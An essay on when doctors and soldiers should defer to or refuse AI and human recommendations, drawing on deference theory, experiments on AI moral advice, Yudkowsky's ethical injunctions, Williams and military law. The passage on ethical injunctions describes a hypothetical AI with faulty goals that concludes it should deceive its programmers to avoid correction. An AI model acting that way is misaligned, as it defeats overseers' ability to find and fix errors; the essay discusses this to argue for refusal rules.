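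A person can accept preemption and still notice some errors. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. Someone who adds up thirty numbers may be wrong by thousands, and nobody could tell without redoing the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, even if only slightly. Raz left open whether a clear mistake releases people from an authority, but he noted that they can look for one without redoing the authority's work. A recommendation to move the ventilator to a man who died an hour ago would be a clear mistake. Nobody can tell whether moving it to B is a mistake without going through the whole triage debate, so the doctor's revulsion doesn't reveal a clear one.

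In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems could be reliable enough to count as authorities, but argues against preemption, in which the system's output replaces the user's own reasons. An authority can miss something the user knows, and a system's good record tempts users to assume that it has already taken everything into account. AI systems also show few of the signs, such as hesitation or incoherence, that show when a human expert is failing. And a doctor who replaces their own reasons with an unexplained output has no reasons left. Lange prefers a *total evidence view*, on which users add the output to their own reasons.

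In Lange's version, users defer by default but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

At least three of these apply to the ventilator software. The hospital may have validated the software's survival forecasts, but not any judgment about whether it is acceptable to take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another. Germany's national ethics council opposes such transfers, while Cameron and colleagues would allow some of them. The software also gives no weight to the act of disconnecting A.

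A defender of preemption could agree about the last point, because an arbitrator's ruling replaces only the reasons that the arbitrator was supposed to weigh. The two views also agree when the system has considered everything. If none of the four conditions applies, Lange's user defers, as Zagzebski's would. Unlike Zagzebski's user, though, Lange's has to keep thinking about the case to notice when a condition does apply. Lange counts this as an advantage, because it keeps experts in practice and gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on accountability or autonomy. Lange also thinks that few current systems qualify as authorities, though some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

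### What is lost by deferring on a moral question?

Even a reliable adviser can seem the wrong source for a moral belief. In 2009 the philosopher Alison Hills described the case of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but begins to wonder whether eating it is wrong. She asks a trustworthy friend, who says it is, and she accepts the answer. People readily defer to others in this way about train times, and the philosopher Sarah McGrath asked why deferring about morality should seem so much stranger if there are moral facts and some people know them better than others.

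Eleanor can know that eating meat is wrong because a friend who knows it told her, but Hills thinks she lacks understanding. She can't explain why it is wrong or work out whether the same reasons apply to oysters. Her conduct may also lack *moral worth*, the credit people deserve for doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right, since she gives up meat because of what her friend said and not because of what happens to animals. Likewise, a doctor who disconnects A only because the software recommends it may do the right thing without grasping why B has the stronger claim.

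Paulina Sliwa replied in 2012 that people often ask friends what they ought to do, especially when they suspect that self-interest or strong feeling is distorting their own view. Asking seems conscientious, and wanting to do right is a good reason to ask. The doctor who has looked after A for two weeks is in much the same position.

David Enoch replied in 2014 that refusing to defer can put other people at risk. In his example, a citizen has to decide whether to support a war and knows that a friend has judged such questions more reliably. If the citizen ignores the friend to reach their own view, they expose strangers to a greater risk of wrongful death for the sake of their own moral achievement. This convincingly answers a doctor who refuses to defer only because they want to understand the decision first, since B could die while the doctor worked it out. But if the software is wrong,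 deferring to it wrongs A. By Enoch's argument, the doctor should minimize the risk of wronging someone, which favours deference only if the software is the more reliable judge.

The doctor's understanding also matters to patients, because without it the doctor can't recognize an exception or explain the decision to A's family. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai warn that people who rely on AI for moral advice may lose the skill of moral judgment, and then have nothing to fall back on when the AI is unavailable. They contrast deference with *inspiration*, which is like pointing at the window instead of telling someone that it is raining. The person who looks sees the rain and no longer depends on the speaker's honesty or competence. Similarly, the software could show the doctor B's records alongside A's and set out what each man stands to lose. If the doctor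 then moves the ventilator because of what they have seen about B, the decision no longer depends on trusting the score. This approach takes time and may fail to persuade a doctor who is wrong.

### Checking a moral record

McGrath has also argued that people have no independent way to find out who judges moral questions well. Doctors have no test for whether their own past moral decisions, or an adviser's, were right.

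Asking people to rate an adviser doesn't show whether it judges well. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people in Britain advice on six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants who read advice that favoured keeping the promise or otherwise helping others rated the adviser's reliability at 73.0 out of 100 on average, while those who read advice that favoured self-interest rated it at 34.7. The selfish advice may have been worse, but the ratings can't establish that, because people think better of an adviser who gives the answer they already prefer.

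A hospital could test a system on cases where nearly everyone agrees, and reject it if, for example, it recommended taking a patient's ventilator because a donor's relative wants it. But passing would be little evidence of how well the system judges disputed cases, where a doctor is most likely to need guidance. The hospital could also check that the answers stay the same when it changes details that shouldn't matter, such as the patients' names, though a system can be consistently wrong. Or reviewers could judge past cases without knowing what the system had recommended, and the hospital could compare the answers. For disputed questions, a figure such as 90% would mostly show how far the system shares the reviewers' opinions, and a commission that splits in half, as Israel's did, provides no standard to measure against.

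The ventilator software applies a moral judgment made by the people who chose to maximize life-years, rather than making one of its own. A doctor can have good reason to defer to those people if they heard objections, consulted patients and had no patient of their own to protect. But if they never discussed taking a ventilator from someone who was using it, they made no judgment about A for the doctor to defer to.

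### How people respond to moral advice from AI

In practice, people defer without checking much. In the same experiment, Landes and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy, but an OpenAI model had written all of it. On a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic, participants given selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end than those given altruistic advice. The stated source made no significant difference, although participants rated the human as more reliable.

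A second experiment, with 490 people, tested whether an adviser's record mattered. Participants first asked a chatbot about problems of their own choosing. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless answers. For example, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant to someone who asked about lazy teammates. The chatbot then advised each participant on one of two moral dilemmas. People who had seen the useless answers trusted it much less, but they changed their minds about as much as the others.

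In the third experiment, 663 people first judged a dilemma and then read a selfish recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as a warning that laptops may become sentient. The recommendation with no reasons, which came with a neutral summary of the dilemma, moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness. Good reasons moved them no further, and absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept a recommendation unless something about it looks obviously wrong. The neutral summary may have caused some of the shift by reminding people of the extra $100, but good reasons still swayed them no more than no reasons did.

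These were small matters, and the advice didn't contradict any strong conviction. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested advice that did contradict strong convictions. At the laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, 165 people judged 18 dilemmas modelled on the trolley problem. In 12 of them, the advice went against accepted moral norms. One group got the advice from actors posing as fellow participants on a video call, another from a supposed AI that gave answers without reasons, and a third from the same AI with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. A control group received no advice.

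On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, the group that heard AI answers without reasons scored 1.56, the group that heard AI answers with reasons scored 1.23, and the group that heard other people scored 1.12. The last two scores did not differ significantly, but with about 40 people in each group, this doesn't prove that the influences were equally strong. Participants also wrote their answers down privately. Among those who had heard other people, 56% of the written answers differed from the spoken ones, compared with 2.6% among those who had heard the AI's reasons. People seem to have gone along with the group to avoid embarrassment, but to have accepted the AI's reasons.

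Reasons may therefore matter more when a recommendation is shocking. In the interviews afterwards, people who had heard only the AI's answers called it soulless or undertrained, while some who had also heard its reasons thought it knew more about morality than they did. A sentence about minimizing harm could weaken a doctor's revulsion in the same way, whether or not it is a good argument for disconnecting A. The doctor can guard against this by restating the reason in their own words and applying it to a different patient, which is roughly what Hills means by understanding.

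People may also defer to avoid responsibility. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked 5,639 people across two studies to choose between donating a mosquito net for one child and vitamin supplements for seven, or to delegate the choice. In the first study, 17% of those who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to another participant. In the second, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. People who could delegate to an AI also rated AI as more capable when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical, which suggests that some of them were talking themselves into trusting it. A doctor who dreads choosing between A and B has a similar motive for believing that the software's judgment is better.

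### Objecting to the machine

Other experiments found the opposite attitude. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies in which people preferred that humans rather than machines make life-and-death decisions in driving, medicine and war, and decide on parole. In one study, participants read about a child who faced paralysis without an operation that carried a 5% risk of death. Some read that a doctor had approved the operation, and others that a computer had. The operation succeeded in both versions, yet participants rated it more acceptable for the doctor to decide (3.43 out of 5) than for the computer (2.71).

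A better record reduced the aversion only when people could compare the doctor and the computer directly. When both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer succeeded 95% of the time, 72% did. But when participants rated just one of them, the higher success rate made no significant difference. In another study, 64 of 100 people wanted a doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted the computer alone. These results could be consistent with the donation studies, since people may dislike machines deciding for others but welcome one that relieves them of a choice.

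Part of the objection concerns how machines decide. In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) asked about 1,500 people to imagine that their health insurer had a new way of deciding which medicines to cover. Participants rated how likely they would be to switch insurers, from 1 (would not) to 5 (would).

| Who decides | No mention of maximizing | Trained to maximize measured outcomes |
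|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

Training an employee to maximize raised the score by 0.56, but training the algorithm raised it by only 0.17, probably because people assume that algorithms maximize anyway. When both had this training, the algorithm still scored 0.42 higher. The remaining gap may reflect dislike of the machine itself, or a belief that an employee would still make exceptions.

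*People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms* (Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2022) reports evidence for the second explanation. Pairs of workers earned money, which a human or a computer then divided between them under a rule chosen earlier. Workers could pay a small fee to choose which of the two applied the rule. When the human could change the rule freely, 55% of the workers chose the human and 18% the computer. When the human would lose their pay for changing it, 14% chose the human, 19% chose the computer, and most had no preference. The samples were small, at about 60 workers each, but the results suggest that people value a human mainly for the ability to depart from a rule. An operator who always deferred to the system would no longer provide this.

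### The colleague test

Some revulsion at a recommendation may therefore be a reaction to its source and not to the act. The doctor can test for this by asking whether the same advice would seem as abhorrent if it came from a trusted colleague.

The comparison is fair only if the colleague reasons the way the software does. People tend to imagine that a colleague has thought about A's family, the hospital's promise to A and what it means to disconnect a living man. The doctor should first imagine a colleague who adds up life-years on paper, considers nothing else and recommends the transfer. If that recommendation seems acceptable but the same advice from the software does not, the doctor is objecting to the machine, which is not evidence that the transfer is wrong.

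If a colleague's calculation also repels the doctor, the doctor can imagine a colleague who has weighed everything and still recommends the transfer. If the revulsion then disappears, the doctor probably objects that the calculation left something out. That can be a good reason to delay acting on the recommendation, provided the doctor can identify what is missing and somebody can check whether it would change the answer. If the revulsion remains, the doctor objects to disconnecting A, whoever recommends it. The objection could still be mistaken, but it deserves as much weight as it would if no machine were involved.

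The test can also show that an operator feels too little revulsion. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022) reports that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, because they are less inclined to suspect an algorithm of prejudice. The discrimination harms its victims just as much either way, so a doctor who feels calm about a recommendation should ask whether they would stay calm if a colleague proposed it.

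## Should some recommendations be refused whatever the calculation says?

An operator who weighs revulsion against a recommendation, or who defers to a better judge, treats every act as open to argument, but some acts may not deserve to be. If a system recommended killing a healthy patient to give his organs to five others, most doctors would refuse without checking its figures. They might think that such a calculation is almost certainly mistaken, or that the killing would be wrong even if the calculation were correct.

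### Ethical injunctions

In *Ethical Injunctions*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, describes an ethical injunction as a rule against doing something "even if it's the right thing to do". One of his examples is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you. He argues that anyone who concludes that such a murder is right is far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found an exception, and so should refuse without redoing the calculation.

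Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose programmers have not finished setting its goals. If the goals contain an error, the AI may conclude that it should deceive the programmers to keep them from correcting it. An AI with the intended goals would hardly ever reach that conclusion. He therefore proposes a rule that the AI shut down if it ever decides that deceiving its programmers is right. The shutdown has to be automatic, since an AI with faulty goals would also calculate that it shouldn't shut down. Yudkowsky thought that an AI that knew its goals were incomplete might keep such a rule even while rewriting its own code, but he had not worked out the mathematics.

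Suppose that 1% of AIs have faulty goals, and that half of the faulty AIs conclude that they should deceive their programmers, compared with only one in 10,000 of the sound ones. Out of a million AIs, 5,000 faulty ones and 99 sound ones would reach this conclusion, so about 98% of those reaching it would be faulty. A recommendation to deceive the programmers would therefore be evidence that the AI's goals are faulty, whether or not anybody finds the recommendation revolting.

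### Corrupted judgment and unforeseen disasters

Yudkowsky argues that people need injunctions too, partly because human judgment is corrupt in predictable ways. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves. To them, the belief feels like a plain fact. His rule is therefore not to cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe even when this *would* benefit the tribe. If the rule covered only cases where cheating *seems* to benefit the tribe, people would answer that in their case the benefit was real.

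The evolutionary story is speculative, but the rule doesn't depend on it. People tend to overrate the public benefit of acts that also benefit themselves, and that is reason enough for the rule. The transplant director at Newark thought that keeping Darryl Young alive would serve future patients, but he was also protecting his own program.

Yudkowsky exempts well-designed AI from this rule because it would have no evolved tendency to be corrupted by power. He would not be alarmed if such an AI judged it right to sacrifice one person to save five. The exemption is of limited use to an operator, who usually can't tell whether a system is well designed. The people who chose the system's objective may also have had something to gain.

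The other reason is that some acts usually turn out well but occasionally end in disaster, for reasons that the decision-maker's model leaves out. Yudkowsky calls these "black swan bets", and his main example is self-deception. A comforting false belief may do no harm for years, then lead the believer to pray instead of seeing a doctor after finding a lump.

Good experiences can make a bet with a rare but very large loss look safe. Suppose an act gains 10 life-years 99 times in 100 and loses 5,000 the other time. It loses about 40 life-years on average, yet someone who did it fifty times would have a 60% chance of seeing only gains.

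### Why not include the risks in the calculation?

One objection is that anyone who knows about these risks can allow for them. Someone who wants to rob a bank for charity could halve the expected benefit to correct for bias, subtract something for unforeseen disasters, and go ahead only if the result was still positive.

Yudkowsky replies that the corrections may be corrupt as well. The would-be robber chooses their size and can easily decide that halving the benefit is enough. He observes that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always seem to argue for less strictness. He also warns people not to wait until they are tempted before deciding whether they have become wiser than the rule.

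Yudkowsky's reply is more convincing the worse people are at rechecking their own reasoning. Suppose calculations favour robbery in 100 cases and are right in 10 of them. On rechecking, the robber approves all 10 sound robberies, but also 30 of the 90 mistaken ones. If a mistaken robbery does as much harm as a sound one does good, refusing all 100 would be better. If the robber approved only five mistaken ones, rechecking would be better. Yudkowsky offers no measurements, but his reply is most plausible when the person rechecking stands to gain from the act. Someone with nothing to gain might check much more accurately, which is a reason to ask an outsider to review the decision if there is time.

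Yudkowsky remains a *consequentialist*, someone who thinks that acts are right or wrong only because of their outcomes. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian (a consequentialist who counts only welfare), attacked rules of this kind in Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism for and against*, calling it "rule worship" to follow a generally useful rule when one knows that breaking it would do more good. Yudkowsky can answer that people in these situations don't know this, however sure they feel. But if somebody did know, his argument would give them no reason to refuse. He thinks it a dodge to insist that nobody could ever know, and he doubts whether he can endorse injunctions that hold in every case.

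### The sinking of the *Hydro*

A case from the Second World War tests the rule. In February 1944, Norwegian saboteurs boarded the ferry *Hydro* to plant a time bomb. The ferry was about to carry Germany-bound heavy water, a material used in some nuclear reactors. A watchman discovered the saboteurs but agreed to keep quiet when they said they were hiding from the Gestapo. Knut Haukelid, one of the saboteurs, considered warning him but only thanked him and shook his hand.

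The explosion killed 14 Norwegians and four German soldiers, according to the historian Ole Kristian Grimnes in Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues (1995), *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945*. The watchman had gone off duty before the ferry sailed, but his replacement died, as another saboteur recalled in the documentary *Hitler's Sunken Secret* (NOVA, 2005).

The saboteurs came very close to killing an innocent person who had helped them, yet Yudkowsky writes that he "can't say a word against it". He says the sinking effectively ended the Nazi atomic weapons program, but that Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb anyway.

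The saboteurs didn't know why heavy water mattered, and they radioed London to say that the operation might not be worth the reprisals. London replied the same day that destroying the cargo was very important. This was in effect a hold followed by a review, but the reviewers were wrong about the central fact, because Germany had given up trying to build a bomb by the autumn of 1942, before the first Allied operation against the heavy-water plant. The ferry's cargo contained about half a ton of pure heavy water, and a single reactor needed about five tons. The sinking did not stop a bomb, but it may have achieved something, since Grimnes thinks a shortage of heavy water may have helped to prevent Germany from getting an experimental reactor to work.

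A strict rule against killing civilians would have saved 18 people and done the Allies little harm. But the planners in London didn't know that. Suppose they had put the chance that the cargo would lead to a bomb at 1%, and thought that such a bomb would kill 100,000 people. Sinking the ferry would then have saved 1,000 lives on average and killed 18 people, although there was a 99% chance that it would save no one.

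The example shows a gap in Yudkowsky's argument. An act that is probably mistaken can still be worth doing, because the override threshold also depends on how bad each error would be. Wrongly sparing the ferry might have been thousands of times worse than wrongly sinking it. But the same reasoning would justify sinking almost any ferry if the planners were frightened enough, and their fear was mistaken. A physicist interviewed by NOVA called the Allies' ignorance of the German program "a critical intelligence failure".

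### Jim and George

If the only objection to an abhorrent act is that the forecast may be wrong, a reliable forecast leaves no objection. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought people rely on this objection too readily. In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, he criticized both utilitarians who appealed to remote side effects and opponents who doubted that the abhorrent act would work. He argued that both tended to treat a merely possible outcome as a probable one because they wanted a calculation to support a conviction that was never based on calculation. He preferred to assume that the forecast was right and ask what could still be wrong with the act.

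Williams's best-known examples come from his half of the book with Smart. Jim, a botanist in South America, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty Indian villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim kills one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. George, a chemist, needs a job to support his family and hears of one in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such research, but if he declines, a more zealous chemist will take the job and advance the work faster.

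A utilitarian would think it obvious that Jim should shoot and George should take the job. Williams objects that this treats people as equally responsible for what they do and for what they fail to prevent. If Jim refuses, Pedro shoots the villagers, and Jim has failed to prevent their deaths but has not killed anyone.

Williams also argues that utilitarianism attacks people's integrity, by which he means acting from their own deepest commitments. George's opposition to these weapons may be part of what his life is about. A utilitarian counts it as one source of satisfaction among many, and expects him to drop it whenever other people's plans tip the total against it. This turns George into a "channel" between everyone's projects and the best-scoring act. An operator who carried out everything an optimizer recommended would be in much the same position.

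This doesn't give an operator a veto. Williams thinks George should refuse, but he thinks the utilitarian is probably right about Jim. He says people can reject consequentialism without accepting a list of acts that are wrong whatever the consequences, and he doubts they could have much faith in such a list unless they thought it had supernatural authority. But he sees a danger in going without one, because people who get used to asking what would justify a terrible act in an extreme case may start to reason that way about ordinary cases.

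Williams's argument gives the ventilator doctor only limited support, even if the doctor is deeply committed to never abandoning a patient. It relies on the difference between Jim's projects and Pedro's, and nobody like Pedro is threatening B, who will die of his illness. B is also a patient at the hospital, so a commitment to patients ought to include him.

### Squeamishness and clean hands

Jim's horror at shooting the villager expresses a judgment that doing so is wrong. A utilitarian might call him squeamish for letting nineteen more people die, but that assumes his judgment is mistaken without showing why. Williams agrees that if the horror were only an unpleasant feeling, it would count for almost nothing against those lives. Similarly, the doctor's distress should have little weight as a harm to be counted, but it may have some as evidence.

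A more serious charge is that people who refuse put their own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. Williams accepts that this can be a fault. He calls it moral self-indulgence, which means caring more about one's image as a good person than about the people one's decision affects. Utilitarians can have the same fault, for example by abandoning someone who depends on them while admiring their own concern for humanity. A doctor who keeps A connected is self-indulgent in this sense if she mainly wants to remain "a doctor who never does that", but not if she does it because of what would otherwise happen to A.

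This clears some people of vanity, but it doesn't answer the complaint of those harmed by the refusal. If Jim refuses, the nineteen villagers he could have saved still die, even if he acts only out of concern for the twentieth. The same is true of B. Motives matter when judging the doctor, but they can't show that refusing was the right decision.

Consequentialists can also accept that people shouldn't always calculate. Railton (1984) distinguishes two views. The first is that an act is right if it actually has the best outcome, and the second is that people should decide by trying to work out which act that is. A *sophisticated consequentialist* accepts the first view and adopts whatever habits of thought lead to the best life overall. In one of Railton's examples, Juan looks after his wife Linda because he loves her, not because he has calculated that he should. When a friend asks about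 needier people, Juan answers that the world would be worse if nobody could have a marriage like theirs. But he would change how he lived if he came to think that way of living was morally indefensible.

A hospital could reason the same way and train its doctors to be unwilling to kill, expecting this to save more lives over many years even if some patients occasionally die because of it. Railton also replies to Williams that deep commitments often come from the family, class or culture in which someone grew up, and that a person who never examines them loses some autonomy. The doctor's commitment to keeping a patient connected may likewise come from medical training, so its depth doesn't show that it is right.

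Williams replies to indirect approaches of this kind that people can't switch off a disposition whenever the calculation requires it. People who are unwilling to kill will sometimes refuse when killing would have the best outcome. A consequentialist who wants doctors to be like that must call some of their refusals wrong while hoping that they never learn to act differently. Williams thinks that calling such a refusal wrong then means little. In practice, a hospital shouldn't train doctors to refuse and then punish them for refusing.

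### Constraints and thresholds

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best outcome, including when one such act would prevent several others like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007, revised 2024) describes two main explanations. In agent-centred theories, each person has a special duty not to do evil themselves. Critics find this self-absorbed, because it lets people avoid doing wrong themselves while the world gets much worse. In patient-centred theories, the victim has a right not to be used as a means without his consent.

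The patient-centred view explains why a surgeon may not kill one patient for his organs, even to save five others. The five can be saved only by using his body. By contrast, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one doesn't use that person, because the five would be saved even if the side track were empty.

A constraint against torture with no exceptions would forbid torturing one innocent person even to save a million. Some deontologists accept this, but many find it fanatical. Under *threshold deontology*, a constraint applies until the consequences of respecting it become terrible enough, and beyond that point the right choice depends on the consequences. The threshold might be the same for every constraint, or it might rise with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it takes much more to justify killing someone than lying to them.

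It is hard to explain where the threshold should be. If torture is permissible to save 1,000 people, why not 900? *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (Hurd, 2018) describes Larry Alexander's objection that thresholds are arbitrary additions meant to save deontology from devastating counterexamples. Thresholds can also create perverse incentives. Suppose an official may kill an innocent person only if this would save at least 1,000 others, and 999 are in danger. The official could put one more person in danger to reach the threshold, then kill the innocent person to save all 1,000.

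A legislature can reasonably set the age of adulthood at 18 even though nobody matures overnight, and a hospital could defend a numerical threshold in the same way. But this defends the threshold only as a convenient policy, and doesn't show that an act that is wrong with 999 lives at stake becomes right with 1,000.

When an operator can only follow or refuse a recommendation, a threshold above which a moral constraint lapses has the same effect as a penalty of the same size for violating it. The two can differ when there are more options. Suppose torturing one person would save 2,000 lives, and torturing a second would save one more. The operator should torture both if the constraint lapses above 1,000 lives, but only one if each act of torture carries a penalty of 1,000 lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear how threshold deontologists should reason once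 they have passed the threshold.

A threshold, like a penalty, offers little protection against an inflated forecast, such as the fear in London that the *Hydro*'s cargo might let Hitler build a bomb. Operators should require stronger evidence for the forecast when the recommended act is more terrible.

### What belongs on the list

A list of acts to refuse doesn't need the supernatural authority that Williams mentions if it is only a policy for operators. Its writers need to show that operators who always refuse these acts will do better than operators who decide each time, even if the acts aren't wrong in every conceivable case. That is plausible for acts that meet three conditions.

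An act can be ruled out whatever the calculation says only if someone can describe it in advance, in terms that let an operator recognize it without repeating the calculation. "Never kill a patient for his organs" is clear enough, but "Never act unjustly" is not, because people would disagree about what it covers.

The act must also rarely be right, even when a calculation favours it, and it must be catastrophic if wrong, meaning far worse than wrongly refusing. Suppose that 90% of the calculations in favour of an act are mistaken, and that wrongly doing it is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing. The override threshold is then 1%, so a second calculation would have to reduce the chance of a mistake from 90% to below 1% to justify going ahead. That would require evidence about 900 times as likely to appear when the recommendation is sound as when it is mistaken. An operator's own recheck will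 almost never be that reliable, so there is little point in rechecking.

Killing patients for their organs and cheating to seize power belong on the list. So do deceiving the people who oversee a system and disabling their means of stopping it, because these acts keep the people most likely to discover a mistake from finding or correcting it. Military law similarly requires soldiers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. Sinking a ferry to stop a weapon is easy to describe, but it doesn't clearly meet the third condition, because wrongly refusing could kill more people than wrongly going ahead. That may be why Yudkowsky could not condemn it.

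The list will still require some refusals that are mistakes. If it needs exceptions, the people responsible for it should add them between cases, after consulting others. An operator who could add an exception during a case would again be relying on the calculation that the list was meant to exclude.

The ventilator transfer is easy to describe in advance: it means taking a ventilator from a patient who is still benefiting from it. But nobody has shown that it is rarely right, and ethicists remain divided over it. A wrongful transfer is also not clearly far worse than a wrongful refusal, since one man dies either way. People who think that disconnecting A would be killing him may disagree, but whether it would be killing is itself disputed.

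Yudkowsky's worry about corrupt motives doesn't favour refusal here either, because the doctor gains nothing by moving the ventilator and would be spared a dreadful task by leaving it where it is. The transfer also wouldn't use A as a means, because the machine would save B just as well if A had never existed. Some agent-centred deontologists would even say that the staff who connected A merely allow him to die when they disconnect him, if they would have been justified in giving the machine to B had they known at the start what they know now.

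A hospital may still decide to forbid such transfers, as German law did until 2025. But it would have to argue that protecting patients like A is worth the deaths of patients like B, not just assume that any calculation favouring B is mistaken.

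## When must a soldier refuse, and can that rule work with AI targeting?

Military law requires soldiers to refuse an order in one situation, when it is *manifestly unlawful*, meaning so plainly criminal that nobody could take it for a lawful command. A court may punish a soldier who obeys such an order. The rule resembles a list of acts to refuse regardless of any calculation, because the soldier only has to recognize the kind of act. But courts developed it for soldiers who took orders from an officer and could often see the people they were ordered to kill. A soldier who works with targeting software may see only coordinates and a score.

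### Obedience and its limits

Soldiers usually rely on their commanders' *rules of engagement*, rather than the law itself, to determine whether they may fire. These rules set out when, where and against whom soldiers may use force. They can be stricter than the law of war but can't permit anything it forbids. For example, the law allows a soldier to shoot an enemy combatant who is asleep, but the rules for a city patrol might allow shooting only at someone who shows hostile intent.

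Soldiers must obey lawful orders, even those they think foolish or wrong, and must refuse manifestly unlawful ones. Courts presume that an order is lawful, so a soldier who refuses one because of a doubtful legal argument risks a conviction. Nohle, in *Reforming Military Obedience*, explains that American courts don't accept disobedience as a way to challenge an order unless the order is clearly unlawful. When deciding whether to refuse, soldiers may also consider only some of the legal limits on a government's power, chiefly those that protect human dignity. They can refuse to shoot a prisoner, for example, but they can't refuse to fight on the grounds that Congress never approved the war.

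A soldier who obeys an unlawful order usually has a defence if the order was not manifestly unlawful. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, allows this defence only if the defendant was legally obliged to obey the order and did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal allowed no such defence, and the legal scholar Or Bassok notes in *Missing in Action* (2016) that lawyers still disagree about what customary international law requires.

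In the United States, the best-known test comes from the case of William Calley, a lieutenant whom the army prosecuted for murdering villagers at My Lai in 1968, during the Vietnam War. Calley said he had followed orders to clear the village. A former military lawyer's column in Deccan Herald quotes the appeal court's ruling that orders are no excuse if the defendant knew they were unlawful, or if a man of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known in the circumstances, even if the defendant didn't.

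In *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, Walker-Munro says that Australian soldiers must seek clarification of an ambiguous order, which in effect puts the order on hold briefly. Walker-Munro also says that the duty to disobey depends on a mistake of fact rather than a mistake of morality. If so, a soldier's horror at an order is no reason to refuse it, although horror matters much more in the most famous judgment on the subject.

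### The black flag

In October 1956, on the eve of Israel's Sinai campaign, Major Shmuel Melinki of the Border Police ordered his officers to kill anyone who broke a curfew in a group of Arab villages inside Israel. The curfew began unusually early that day, and villagers out at work didn't know about it. As they came home to Kafr Qasim, policemen shot 43 of them dead, including women and children.

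The same order applied to seven other villages, but none suffered a massacre. Bassok describes several officers who softened the order before the curfew began and others who disobeyed once they saw whom they would have to shoot. A sergeant named Lampert passed the order on to his men, then met a 14-year-old boy with his sheep and an old man with a wagon, and let both go home. Captain Levi, who encouraged his men to disobey, told the court that the order had seemed logical in the briefing room but was hard to carry out when he saw the people. One judge dissented from this account and attributed the different outcomes to factors such as better roads and more obedient villagers.

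The military court that tried the policemen wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a warning flying above it "like a black flag". The court excluded illegality that only a legal expert could detect. The unlawfulness must be "piercing the eye and revolting the heart", provided the eye isn't blind and the heart isn't corrupt. The standard was thus the revulsion of a decent person, so a policeman who felt nothing while he fired was still guilty.

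Levi's testimony raises a problem for this standard. The order didn't revolt him until he saw the villagers, though it was just as criminal in the briefing room, where he could have recognized that from the words alone.

### Illegal or repulsive?

Bassok argues that courts and scholars have conflated two tests for whether an order is manifestly unlawful. An order meets the *reason-based* test if its illegality is obvious to anyone who thinks about it, and the *emotion-based* test if it is morally repulsive. The tests usually give the same result, but they differ when a major who is late for a routine event tells his driver to exceed the speed limit by ten miles an hour. The order is obviously illegal but not morally repulsive, so the driver should refuse it under the first test and obey it under the second.

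A more serious case is what the Israeli army called the Early Warning Procedure. Soldiers who wanted to arrest a suspect in the occupied territories would ask a Palestinian neighbour to walk to the suspect's house and tell him to come out. The army used the procedure hundreds of times between 2002 and 2005, until the Supreme Court ruled it unlawful. The army's lawyers and the attorney general had approved it, so its illegality could hardly have been obvious to a soldier who asked about the order. The soldier might still have found it repulsive to send an unarmed man towards a house that could contain gunmen or a booby trap.

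A soldier who refused on that ground would have reached the Supreme Court's conclusion before the Court did. But as Bassok acknowledges, revulsion doesn't reliably follow the law. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected accounts from soldiers who had an enemy in their sights, noticed that he was smoking or taking a bath, and couldn't shoot him, though the law allowed it. Many other soldiers have watched massacres without apparent revulsion. The emotion-based test may catch some orders that lawyers miss, but it will also lead soldiers to refuse lawful ones.

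### Why the test is narrow

A former military lawyer who used to approve strikes in Iraq compares two orders in Deccan Herald. In one, a pilot must bomb a farmhouse after ground troops chase insurgents into it. The pilot asks whether civilians are inside and hears only that a lawyer has cleared the strike. In the other, a company commander tells a platoon leader to shoot a captured man who organized the bombing of a wedding. The former military lawyer thinks the pilot should drop the bomb and the platoon leader should refuse. The platoon leader needs no more information to know that shooting a prisoner is murder, but the pilot can't judge the strike without facts that other people have.

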